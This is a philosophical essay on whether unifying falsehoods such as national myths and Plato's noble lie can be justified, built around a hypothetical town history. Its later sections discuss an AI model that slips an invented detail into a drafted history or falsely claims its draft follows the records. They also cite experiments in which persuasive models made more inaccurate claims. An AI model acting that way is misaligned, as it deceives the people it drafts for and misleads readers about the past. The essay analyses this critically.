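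A test of whether falsehood helps would give comparable groups two versions of a story that differ mainly in accuracy. In the town's case, some residents might read that both villages voted, and others might read about the annexation and then about the school that the children shared from 1923. None of these studies made this comparison. They provide evidence that slanted material can change attitudes, but not that the slant was necessary.

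### A football match

If falsehood were necessary, true material shouldn't work. International football is a convenient test because everyone can check the score.

*Building Nations through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2020) examines whether national team matches affect national and ethnic identity in African countries. It uses the Afrobarometer opinion survey, which asked people whether they identified more with their ethnic group or with their nation. About 37,000 of them happened to be interviewed within fifteen days of an official match. The researchers compared people interviewed after a win with people interviewed just before the match.

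Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante later found errors in their data and published revised figures in *Correction to “Building Nations through Shared Experiences”* (2024). After a win, people were 29% less likely to put their ethnic group first, a drop of about four percentage points. Trust in other ethnic groups rose by 30%. Wins in friendly matches had no such effect on identity, so the effect seems to depend on the stakes. In the corrected data, the effects of wins are also harder to distinguish from those of draws, which suggests that going through an important match together may have almost as much effect as winning it.

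The researchers also found that countries that barely qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations had 8% fewer episodes of conflict over roughly the next six months than countries that barely missed out. In a working-paper version of the study, Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues reported that general euphoria or optimism did not explain the change in attitudes.

The unifying content here was a real event, so nobody had to be misled about it. It affected ethnic identification considerably, at least for a couple of weeks. Together with *New Dawn*, this is strong evidence against the idea that a group can only become more united by believing something false.

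But Renan's defenders can reply that a football win only unites people who already think of the team as theirs, and that they may think so because of a flag, an anthem and a school history that leaves out the massacres. The win's effect would then depend on unity that older myths created. The study can't rule this out, because every country in it already had a national story. It does suggest that a government that wants more unity next year doesn't need to invent a new falsehood.

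The same difficulty affects the claim that groups need shared stories at all. Anderson gives a good reason to think that people who never meet need some common idea of who they are, but that idea could come from a team or from living under the same laws. The experiments in Rwanda support the weaker claim that stories can help. To show that groups need them, researchers would have to see how groups without a shared story fare, and it isn't obvious where to find such groups.

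### When people find out

A false story may bring people together for a while, but whether it is worth telling, even if unity is the only goal, also depends on what happens when they learn the truth.

Renan thought exposure was dangerous. He says the kings of France built the nation, but once people saw the king too closely, he lost his prestige and the nation cursed him. Yet Renan also remarks that the nation was able to go on without the kingdom the day after it fell, so in his own example the country survived losing the figure who had united it. One episode described in a few lines is weak evidence either way.

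None of the research on radio, textbooks or football tested how people react when told that a unifying story is false, but a few findings are still relevant. One message of the Rwandan radio programme was that mass violence doesn't come suddenly. Many of Paluck's participants rejected this because the genocide they had lived through had taken them by surprise. One said it "fell upon us like a sudden rain". Paluck thinks people may be especially resistant to messages about things they have experienced themselves, and she cites research in which readers judged fiction more critically when it resembled their own lives. If that is right, the people wronged by a false history are often the least likely to accept it.

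Pressure to adopt a national identity can also backfire. Cantoni and colleagues cite Fouka's finding that policies to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century had the opposite of their intended effect. These were policies rather than stories, so the parallel is loose. The Chinese students' opinions changed even though they knew who was behind their textbooks, so general suspicion of a source evidently doesn't make people immune to its influence. People might react differently if they learned that a particular sentence about their own family was false.

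Exposure could damage people's trust in the council, their affection for the town or their trust in their neighbours, and not necessarily all three. A resident who learns about the annexation might stop trusting the council but remain fond of the town. She might also trust her neighbours less if she suspects that families from the larger village knew all along. Those families might be ashamed of the true account, refuse to believe it, or think better of the council for printing it, much as truth commissions hope people will. To find out which reaction is most common, a study would have to follow both sets of families and ask about the council, the town and the neighbours separately.

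The council is in a worse position than a ruler whose secret might come out one day, because the miller's grandchildren and anyone who has read the records already know what happened. If a booklet claimed that both villages voted, they could tell their neighbours it was false the day it came out.

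## Whether a useful falsehood can be justified to the people meant to believe it

A council caught lying about 1921 might say it lied for the residents' own good. Even if the lie made the town friendlier, the residents could still object to how the council had treated them. The most famous discussion of this kind of lie is in Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC in which Socrates and his companions design a perfectly just city.

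### Plato's noble lie

Near the end of Book 3, after describing how the city will educate its future rulers, Socrates proposes "one noble lie". He is so embarrassed by it that his companion Glaucon has to coax it out of him. The citizens are to believe that their upbringing was like a dream, and that they really spent those years being formed under the ground, along with their weapons and tools. When they were complete, the earth, their mother, sent them up. They must therefore defend the land as they would a mother, and think of their fellow citizens as brothers.

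The second part of the story explains why some of these brothers rule over others. A god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who assist them, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Children mostly take after their parents, but golden parents sometimes have a silver child, or silver parents a golden one. The god's most important command to the rulers is to watch for these exceptions. If their own child has iron or bronze in its soul, they must send it down to the farmers and craftsmen without pity, and they must promote a craftsman's child who has gold. An oracle warns that the city will fall if someone of iron or bronze guards it.

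Socrates asks whether there is any way to make people believe the story. Glaucon can't think of one for the first generation, but he thinks their children and later generations could come to believe it. Socrates answers that even this would help people care more for the city and one another.

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked the story in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). According to *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie* (Rowett, 2015), Popper considered it pure racist propaganda, with which Plato wanted to deceive people into accepting an unnatural class system as natural. The command to demote rulers' own children counts against the racial part of this charge, since a hereditary ruling class would gain little from it. Rowett thinks Plato was attacking inherited privilege and wanted a shoemaker's son who was fit to be king to become king.

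But Popper's complaint about deception doesn't depend on heredity. A city could sort its children fairly and still wrong them by telling them a god had done the sorting. Elsewhere in the *Republic*, Plato would have the rulers deceive people by rigging a lottery for sexual partners, so that the best citizens have the most children and the losers blame their luck. Rowett accepts that this is genuine lying, because the rulers conceal something from the people it affects.

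Barney (2022), in *The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie'*, argues that Socrates wants to persuade the rulers and soldiers first, and that the god's main command concerns what rulers do. Many readers assume instead that the noble lie is meant for the lower class, who can't follow the philosophical case for letting the rulers rule. Rulers and soldiers need the story because parents find it extraordinarily hard to treat their own children impartially. On this reading, the noble lie belongs to a type that Socrates approved earlier in the dialogue, a lie told to friends, like a drug, to stop them from doing something bad out of madness or folly.

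It is also unclear which part of the story is the lie. Gonda, in *A New Interpretation of the Noble Lie*, points out that Socrates speaks of one lie, and that Glaucon, before hearing anything about metals, says Socrates was right to be ashamed of it. People in Plato's ideal city differ in their fitness to rule, so Gonda takes the metals to express something true. On Gonda's reading, the lie is that citizens are relatives by nature, when law and custom made them fellow citizens. Gonda finds traces of the same idea in modern states, which call becoming a citizen "naturalization".

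Barney also thinks the false part is the kinship, and sees both good and bad in this. A city can create solidarity among whoever comes to live there, without common ancestry, but it does so by teaching them that the bond had always existed, which is never true.

Rowett doubts that the story really deceives anyone. She takes the "birth" from the earth to mean leaving school and becoming an adult citizen. Those who go on to study philosophy realise that they spent their youth among mere images of beauty and justice, which Socrates elsewhere calls dreaming, so they can accept the story as a good metaphor for their education. This explains how the rulers could believe it, but Rowett concedes that ordinary citizens will believe it without understanding why it is true. If some of them take it literally, the rulers are still leaving them with a false belief.

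Schofield's *The Noble Lie* (2007) calls the story a charter myth, one that gives a community its identity and justifies its institutions. Schofield still defends the translation "lie" over softer words such as "fiction". The two descriptions are compatible because a city can recite its charter myth openly while hiding that someone made it up.

One might also read the story as a test of its hearers, though this is hard to reconcile with Socrates' hope of persuading the rulers above all. Shortly before telling it, he says the city must test its future rulers from childhood to see whether anyone can trick them out of their convictions, so perhaps the best of them should see through the tale.

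### The modern defence of national myths

Some modern philosophers defend milder myths than Plato's for a similar reason. Miller argued in *In Defence of Nationality* (1993) that national identities are inevitably partly mythical, yet meet a pressing need for solidarity in large, anonymous societies. Abizadeh quotes and criticises a stronger claim from Miller's book *On Nationality* (1995), that it may not be rational to discard a false belief if it contributes significantly to valuable social relations. Miller thought national myths do this by presenting ancestors as examples to live up to and by reassuring people that their community has continued through the generations.

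This claim is about keeping beliefs that people already hold. Justifying a new falsehood written for them takes a further argument, and Abizadeh notes that Miller doesn't endorse outright lies. Even with an existing belief, a resident who learns that only the larger village voted can't go on believing that both did just because the belief is good for the town. She can keep quiet, but that preserves only her neighbours' belief.

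Abizadeh also says Miller has to show that unity is worth having even if the myth's account of the past is false, and that the myth doesn't do too much harm in securing it, for example by subjecting one group to another.

Miller's answer to the worry about subjection is that the important distinction may be between national identities that emerge from open debate, to which everyone can contribute, and those that a government imposes by repression and indoctrination, rather than between true and false history. If the smaller village's descendants have had an equal say in the town's story, they have less reason to complain that the larger village is using it to dominate them.

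Another defence of nationalism, the philosopher David Archard's *Myths, Lies and Historical Truth* (1995), observes that myths often survive rational criticism. Abizadeh agrees, but replies that this doesn't entitle a state to shield them from it. The more durable a myth is, the less protection it needs. Archard's observation still suggests that open debate may be less effective at removing falsehoods than Miller hopes. In *Not all nationalism is an unconditional evil*, a newspaper extract from a lecture, Archard also argues that a sense of common inheritance may be what motivates people to take part in governing themselves. But democracy gives them control over how they live together, he says, and not over the terms of their national identity.

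### Why open debate can't produce a useful falsehood

Abizadeh's main argument is that Miller can't have both the myths and the open debate. It applies to stories that have to pass as history, and it has four steps:

1. The myth unites people only if they believe it.
2. People who put forward a claim because it would be useful, knowing that it is false or that they made it up, don't believe it themselves. If everyone knows that this is how the debate works, nobody will take what they hear as information about the past. They will learn only that the claim would be useful to believe.
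3. For the myth to work, therefore, some people must know what the debate is really for, and the rest must think that it is an attempt to find out what happened.
4. The rest could discover the truth by asking how the debate works, so those in the know must also conceal the arrangement. They need a second lie to protect the first.

Suppose the council proposed at a public meeting that, for the sake of harmony, everyone should believe that both villages voted in 1921. The residents could pass the motion unanimously, but that wouldn't make them believe the claim. To convince them, the council would have to present it as the result of research. In Abizadeh's phrase, people can believe the products of a Ministry of Myth only if they think those products come from a Ministry of Truth.

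His real example is the Office of Strategic Influence, a Pentagon office meant to place stories in foreign news media. In February 2002, an official's remarks to the *New York Times* implied that the office would spread disinformation. The Pentagon denied it would lie, but within about a week Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld closed the office, saying the reports had left it unable to function.

If the people who know a story is false have interests of their own, they can also choose myths that protect their position. The others can't object, because they don't know that anyone made a choice. Open debate was supposed to prevent this domination.

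Miller expects national stories that emerge from open debate to very rarely deny historical facts outright. Abizadeh thinks he is probably right, but only because people in a free debate challenge claims they think are false. Someone who objects at a public meeting, "My family never had a vote," is appealing to the truth, which Miller had said need not be the test of a national story. Without such appeals, it is hard to see what would keep falsehoods out of the story.

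The new politics textbooks in China influenced students who knew who was behind them, but this doesn't refute the second step, because knowing that a textbook has a political purpose is different from knowing that it describes an invented event. Abizadeh also claims only that belief in an invented story would not withstand full critical discussion, not that nobody could come to believe it. His argument is therefore better evidence that a government can't openly justify a useful falsehood than that the falsehood wouldn't work.

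Another reply to the first step is that people can value a story without quite believing it. Barney suggests that Plato's rulers might half-believe the noble lie, somewhere between conviction and playing along. She doesn't settle how transparent a city could be about such a story before the story stopped working.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* develops a similar idea with what it calls partial myths, which are embellished stories about real people or events. Nobody rang the Liberty Bell in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776, and Paul Revere didn't ride all the way from Lexington to Concord. Some Americans take these stories literally, but others know the details are wrong and retell them because the stories belong to a larger account of a revolution that did happen. *Nationalism* argues that suspending disbelief can be reasonable in such cases.

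This is a good defence of the Liberty Bell story, but it applies to few others. Nobody's authority depends on whether the bell rang, so Americans lose little by admitting that it didn't. They would lose more by admitting that Hawaii's annexation wasn't voluntary. The entry opposes outright falsification of the national past, and its test for a story is whether all present members of the nation can identify with it. It criticises the popular picture of the American Revolution as a united rising against Britain on that ground, because the picture leaves out the conflict between patriots and loyalists, and with it the many Black Americans who fought on the loyalist side.

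### A betrayal that everyone wants to bury

Glaucon's remark about later generations suggests a way around Abizadeh's argument. The people who know the truth and the people who believe the myth could be parents and their descendants rather than rulers and subjects.

Abizadeh himself gives a difficult case of this kind. A democratic country with two social groups has just won a war against an enemy that wanted to enslave it. During the celebrations, it comes out that many members of the minority betrayed their fellow citizens to the enemy, sending large numbers to their deaths. Because the informers acted under threat of death, the majority's anger softens, but its bitterness lasts. The minority feels ashamed, resentful and increasingly alienated. Everyone realises they would be better off if the country buried the episode. They decide democratically to write an alternative history, forge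 documents to support it and restrict access to the evidence, so that future generations can live without the memory.

Everyone who takes part in the decision knows the facts, so no elite is exploiting anyone here. The minority, which we might expect to suffer from a false history, has a great deal to gain from this one. People can sometimes act rationally by restricting their own future choices, and the citizens might compare themselves to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

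Abizadeh replies that Ulysses restricted what he could do, whereas these citizens are restricting what people in their country can know. Ulysses knew throughout that he was tied up and why, but later citizens must not know that anything was hidden from them. They therefore need false beliefs about their archives and schools as well as the war. It is hard to see how a country could set up such institutions through open procedures and then keep their purpose secret.

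Abizadeh then turns to Thomas Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), which argued that a state may have only those powers that citizens could recognise while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. For Scanlon, an autonomous person decides for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. They can accept a duty to obey the law, but not a duty to believe that the state is right. Scanlon concluded that autonomous people could not let the state restrict expression to protect them from false beliefs. Abizadeh adds that they also could not let it restrict expression to protect them from true beliefs.

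Scanlon allowed an exception for people who know that their judgement is poor on some subject. They may agree to let others shield them from distracting information for a time, provided that they review the arrangement periodically. This exception does little to justify the burial, because the citizens can't review it properly without learning what they buried. If they leave the review to a committee, one group again knows what the public doesn't.

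They could try to avoid a permanent institution by destroying the records once and for all. Abizadeh takes this possibility seriously, but points out that a single act of destruction has permanent effects. The people who will live with the false history had no vote, and nobody can predict their future interests. For example, fifty years later a politician might revive the rumour that the minority had helped the enemy. The minority's descendants would want to prove that their grandparents had acted under threat of death, but their grandparents had voted to destroy the proof.

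Abizadeh doesn't claim to have fully dealt with the case, and grants that it raises a real problem for liberal democracy. The case seems to me a weaker argument for lying than it first appears, because the citizens have other options.

They could forgive the betrayals, or agree not to keep bringing them up, without forging anything. Abizadeh himself thinks citizens and political leaders may sometimes have good ethical reasons for such restraint, as long as others remain free to disagree.

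### What a community can still justify

The argument does not apply to shared fiction. Residents can debate the river legend openly without spoiling it, since nobody has to believe it. Abizadeh thinks Miller's proposal works well here, because a group that dislikes a legend can offer another. But some defenders of national myths value them because people take them for granted. A legend that anyone may challenge loses that advantage, so it has to appeal to people by expressing something they care about.

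A community can also choose which true facts to emphasise. Abizadeh thinks Miller is partly right here, since people's needs and interests properly affect what they consider significant, though not what happened. The town's residents could reasonably vote on how many pages of the booklet to give the new school, but a vote couldn't make it true that the smaller village took part in the decision of 1921.

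Miller's later work fits this distinction fairly well. In *The Coherence of Liberal Nationalism* (2020), he describes how each generation revises its national history, finding new heroes and villains and looking more critically at old triumphs. He thinks everyone should be able to contribute on an equal footing, with no privileged guardians of the national identity. Where a country needs a single answer, as it may with a school curriculum, he would let the majority decide but recognise minority views where possible. Most of this concerns selection and judgement, which Abizadeh also leaves to public debate. In this work, Miller doesn't answer the charge that useful falsehoods defeat themselves in open debate.

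Abizadeh argues that participants in the debate need both equal access and the freedom to show that a claim is false. He thinks the participants should sometimes include foreigners. For example, Koreans may need to be able to contest official Japanese myths that whitewash atrocities in the Second World War, even though they have no vote in Japan.

Emergencies may justify some deception. A government might mislead an invader about where its troops are, and its own citizens might believe the same false report. The citizens could approve such a policy in advance without knowing the details, and the government could tell them the truth after the war. This defence doesn't apply to a founding myth that works only if people believe it is history, because revealing the truth at any later date would end the benefit.

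### Without liberal democratic norms

Abizadeh takes freedom of expression and public justification for granted. He asks whether someone who accepts these norms can consistently defend national myths, and doesn't try to persuade anyone who rejects them. If every liberal democracy turned out to need false history to survive, he thinks this might show that liberal democracy was unviable, but it wouldn't make the false history legitimate. The evidence from African football and the Rwandan soap opera makes that possibility less worrying.

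The four steps would still describe how a useful falsehood works in a state without these norms. The people spreading it would still need believers and have to hide what they were doing. But rulers who thought they were entitled to manage people's beliefs wouldn't see the secrecy as an objection. Abizadeh compares this attitude to what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "Government House utilitarianism", in which an enlightened few promote everyone's welfare using principles they keep secret from everyone else. Such rulers would still have to show that the myth did more good than harm and that they weren't simply serving themselves, but the people who believed it couldn't check either claim.

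Plato gives a reason for concern that doesn't depend on liberal democracy. In Book 2 of the *Republic*, Socrates distinguishes useful lies, which exist only in words, from "true lies", which are false beliefs in the soul about the most important matters. He says that everyone hates a true lie and nobody accepts one willingly. Barney suggests that the noble lie may plant such a belief, because it misleads the citizens about what binds them together.

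## What a model is responsible for when it drafts someone else's story

In the *Republic*, Socrates makes up the noble lie, but other people would have to tell it to the citizens. Similarly, a model may draft the town's anniversary story, but the council decides whether to use it, prints it under the town's crest and deals with the complaints. One might therefore defend the model by arguing that the story is the council's speech, so the model asserts nothing and so cannot be lying. We might call this the ghostwriter argument.

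### Whose speech is it?

The sociologist Erving Goffman pointed out that the word "speaker" covers several jobs, which different people can do. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) summarises them. The animator produces the words, for instance by reading them aloud. The author composes them, and the principal is socially responsible for them. The speech may also portray a character, called a figure. If the mayor reads the anniversary story at a dinner, the mayor is the animator, the model is the author and the council is the principal. An elder who makes a speech within the story is a figure.

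Human speechwriters already work like this. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric* describes them as authors who are neither animators, who speak the words, nor principals, whose positions the words express. It recounts how someone asked Ted Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's speechwriter, after a talk whether he had written Kennedy's famous line about what you can do for your country. Sorensen hesitated, then answered "Ask not," the first two words of the line.

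The ghostwriter argument is right about the draft itself, because the council can cut any sentence it dislikes and only the council has standing to speak for the town. Developers' honesty rules rely on a similar division. But the argument doesn't cover what the model tells the clerk. If the model sends the draft with a note that everything in it comes from the records, the model is making a sincere assertion. If it made up the handshake on the bridge, the note is false and misleads the clerk.

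Even without a note, the argument depends on the principal knowing what it is adopting. Suppose the clerk pastes in the records and asks for a warm account, and the model adds the handshake without saying so. The councillors reasonably assume the handshake comes from an old document and print it in good faith. They are still socially responsible for the booklet, but they never chose to tell residents something that nobody could verify. A speechwriter who slipped an invented fact into a president's speech could hardly defend himself by saying the words were now the president's.

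Some philosophers would defend the model more broadly, by arguing that it has no real intentions and so can't assert anything in any setting. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the reply that even if we call the output "quasi-assertion", people may still learn from it as they would from an assertion. For example, passengers can rely on an airport loudspeaker announcement of a gate change whether it comes from an employee or a computer. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) look for a middle position. They reject the views that chatbots assert only as proxies and that their assertions are a kind of fiction. They propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", a category they arrive at by considering how assertion develops.

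What a model is responsible for depends partly on what assertion is. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion into four families, which define it by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. The last family suits the ghostwriter argument best, since the council, not the model, takes on a commitment to residents.

Whether models can make assertions matters little for the booklet, though. Ted Sorensen could make assertions, but he wasn't making one when he drafted a speech for Kennedy. The broader defence, that models can't assert anything, also excuses too much. If a resident asked the model directly whether both villages voted and it answered yes, she would be just as wrong about 1921 even if a philosopher wouldn't call the answer a lie.

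### Helping someone else to deceive

Suppose the council hires a human ghostwriter who has read the records, and tells him to write that both villages voted. He writes it and never speaks to a resident. He may not have lied to anyone, but newcomers to the town now believe something false partly because of his work.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a way to assess people in his position. They define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits, and the contribution must be at least potentially causal. In their view, a helper who contributes knowingly can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose.

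How much blame the helper deserves depends on four things, which the reading notes *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* set out as a formula:

$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S)$$

Here *R* is the helper's responsibility for the contribution, *B* is the badness of the main wrong, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is the extent to which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody could measure these quantities precisely, but the formula is still useful. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but her *R* is zero, so she deserves no blame. A helper who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose has an *S* of zero, but the first term can still be large. The result is only *pro tanto* blame, which good reasons for helping might outweigh.

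A helper's responsibility depends on whether they act voluntarily, know that they are contributing and know that the act is wrong. If the clerk pastes in the records and then asks for a sentence saying that both villages voted, the model has the evidence that the sentence is false. If the clerk just says that both villages voted, the model can't check, and it would be unreasonable to treat every clerk as a suspect. Lack of information is a weaker excuse for famous events, because a model trained on a large share of the published writing about Hawaii has the history of 1893 even if a ministry official doesn't supply it.

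Ignorance is also a poor excuse when one question would remove it. The model could ask whether the town has records of the vote, which would take the clerk a few seconds to answer. But users would soon switch to another product if a model questioned every detail of every local history, and a dishonest clerk could make up an answer.

It isn't clear that a model can be responsible for anything. If it can't, *R* is zero and the formula gives it no blame. But we can ask the same questions about the people who set up the arrangement. The developer never sees the clerk's request, but it influences in advance how the model will respond, and with millions of users it can be almost certain that some will ask for false history. A company that sells word processors can be equally certain that some customers will type lies, but a word processor doesn't compose the lies or supply the details that make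 them convincing.

The contribution factor includes what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. This is the share of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the helper's act is essential. Suppose the council is determined to print that both villages voted. Without the first model's help, there is a 60% chance that the clerk would write the sentence himself, a 30% chance that he would get it from another company's model, and a 10% chance that he would give up. The first model's help is essential only in the last case, so its centrality is 10%.

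A model nearly always has low centrality when it writes a single false sentence, because anyone can write "Both villages voted." Its help matters more when the task takes skill or a lot of work. The founder of the small religious community may be unable to write two hundred sayings in a consistent ancient style, and a ministry may struggle to produce a false history for every school year with matching exercises and teachers' notes.

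Excusing helpers because someone else would have done the job has an obvious problem. If ten companies offer equally good models, each can point to the other nine, and none seems to have contributed much. Low centrality does reduce a helper's contribution, but *What is complicity?*, a longer set of notes on the same account, lists other factors, including how close the help is to the wrong, whether its effects are reversible and whether the helper had a role in planning. A draft is fairly easy to withdraw while it is on the clerk's screen, but much harder once it has reached every household.

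The planning role may be the most important of these for a model. If the clerk asks only for something that will make everyone feel they belong, and the model invents the joint vote, it is odd to call the model an accomplice, because the council hadn't planned a deception and the false claim started with the model. A model that invents a falsehood in response to an innocent request has contributed more to it than a model that writes one on instruction.

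The seriousness of the main wrong varies just as widely. Few customers will be much worse off for wrongly believing that a coffee company started in a garage. A textbook that says Hawaiians consented to annexation affects how pupils judge a current political dispute, and the false claim about 1921 could hurt the miller's descendants if they ever ask for his land back. It also matters whether readers can find out the truth. An adult in the town can visit the archive, but a ten-year-old studying for an exam will learn what the chapter says.

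If the clerk has supplied the records and the model writes the false sentence anyway, whoever is responsible for the model's conduct bears some blame under the formula. The blame is fairly small because the sentence is easy to write without help and the harm is probably modest. But the model could have written about the shared school without the false vote, so it is hard to find a benefit that outweighs the blame.

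### A writer with millions of clients

This comparison with a human ghostwriter leaves out some differences. A human takes days over a draft, charges for it, and may refuse the job or mention it to a friend. Hiding the wartime betrayals in Abizadeh's example would normally take many writers and forgers, any of whom might talk. With a capable model, a few officials could produce most of the writing, so fewer people would have to keep the secret.

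Cheap drafting also helps the other side. The smaller village's descendants may never have had the money for a professional writer, but they could now produce their own account of 1921 in an evening.

A model's habits are harder to offset. A sentimental ghostwriter who ends every local history with a handshake might spoil a few dozen booklets. If a popular model has the same habit, thousands of towns could end up with an invented handshake in their histories. Research on persuasion provides the best evidence that such habits can change across a whole product at once.

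*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The experiments covered 707 issues. The researchers used a language model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

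The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The same instruction also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. In the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

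The researchers also compared that version of GPT-4o with one from August 2024. The two were thought to be the same size, but OpenAI had trained them further in different ways. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. People who used it for persuasion probably did not know about either change.

The models' falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points and it was no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the increase was so small. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. These results fit the evidence from football and radio that a group can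 become more united without believing anything false.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in 18,978 conversations. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The models also raised about three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity.

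The advantage seems to have come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

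Neither set of experiments tested unifying stories. Participants discussed policies, and nobody measured whether they felt closer to their neighbours. In the 2025 experiments, conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from one, so the results are more relevant to a council that puts a chatbot on its website to talk about the town's past than to one that prints a booklet. Repetition might matter too, since pupils hear a national story every year and the participants had one or a few conversations.

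Readers may not be able to protect themselves from inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models.

Models can also write a different version for each reader. The council could send the larger village's families a story about generous founders and the smaller village's families a story about a proud people who chose partnership. The 2025 experiments suggest that this would gain the council little, because tailoring messages to individuals added only 0.43 points to persuasion on average. The main objection to tailored histories is that residents who receive different booklets can't easily challenge what the others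 have read, and Abizadeh relies on open challenge to keep falsehoods out of a shared story. Two incompatible versions would also leave the town without a shared story. Tailoring that changes only the vocabulary, say for younger children, doesn't have these problems.

### Should a company decide what a people may say about itself?

Making models refuse anything doubtful might keep their habits from spreading errors that readers can't spot, but it would also give a handful of developers a say in how other people describe their own past. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a version of this worry about persuasion in general. Even if both sides of a dispute have equal access to the best models, the companies that supply them can tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

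A small nation might reasonably resent a foreign company that lectured it about its independence struggle. The company's staff may know little about the country, and the written sources a model learns from may come mostly from the country's former rulers. The model could then treat oral traditions as claims without evidence. The town has the same problem on a smaller scale if the larger village kept the records.

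Scanlon's argument against state restrictions on expression doesn't apply directly here, because a company that declines to write a sentence hasn't stopped the council from printing it. Writers often turn down commissions, and few people think this violates the client's freedom of speech. The comparison with writers gets weaker as people depend more on a few suppliers. If every convenient writing tool refused to describe the annexation as unjust, the smaller village's descendants would still be legally free to say so, but they would be at a disadvantage.

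The objection's strength depends on what the model refuses to write. If a company's model declines to write that the smaller village voted, the town loses little of its self-government. But the company has no special authority over which true facts the booklet should emphasise. Omissions are harder, because a drafter has to judge what matters before it can say that something important is missing. The model can tell the clerk what it thinks readers will miss and leave the decision to the council, as a good human ghostwriter probably would.

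### What an AI label tells readers

Another proposal is to leave the story unchanged and tell readers that AI wrote it. Readers would then know who wrote the story, but would learn very little about what happened in 1921. A rule requiring labels on AI text would apply to a model's accurate account of the annexation, but not to a councillor's false account, written without AI, in which both villages voted.

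Researchers distinguish labels that describe how a text was produced from labels that warn it may mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but that warnings about harm were better suited to discouraging sharing. For the river legend, "This is a legend" would help readers more than "AI wrote this", because they would know how to take the story.

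*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told that an expert AI model had written theirs, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it had no significant effect on how far they changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would make people more careful with a false message.

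Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, had a representative sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income in the style of a BBC news page. An AI label lowered participants' rating of the article's accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and made them less interested in the policy, but didn't change their support for it.

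Some earlier studies found that AI labels reduced persuasiveness more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. Asking people how persuasive an argument seems is different from measuring whether it changed their minds, which may explain part of the disagreement. For openly fictional stories, a label may do little harm. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on how much 254 readers enjoyed very short stories, so a council could probably admit that a model wrote the river legend without spoiling it.

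Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which people find items without a warning more credible when other items carry one, even after someone explains the labelling policy. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which AI labels reduced belief in true claims and increased belief in unlabelled, misleading AI content. In the town, a label on the accurate account might make the councillor's false one seem more credible.

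### The European rule and its exception

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires some of these labels. Organisations that use AI professionally must disclose that text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

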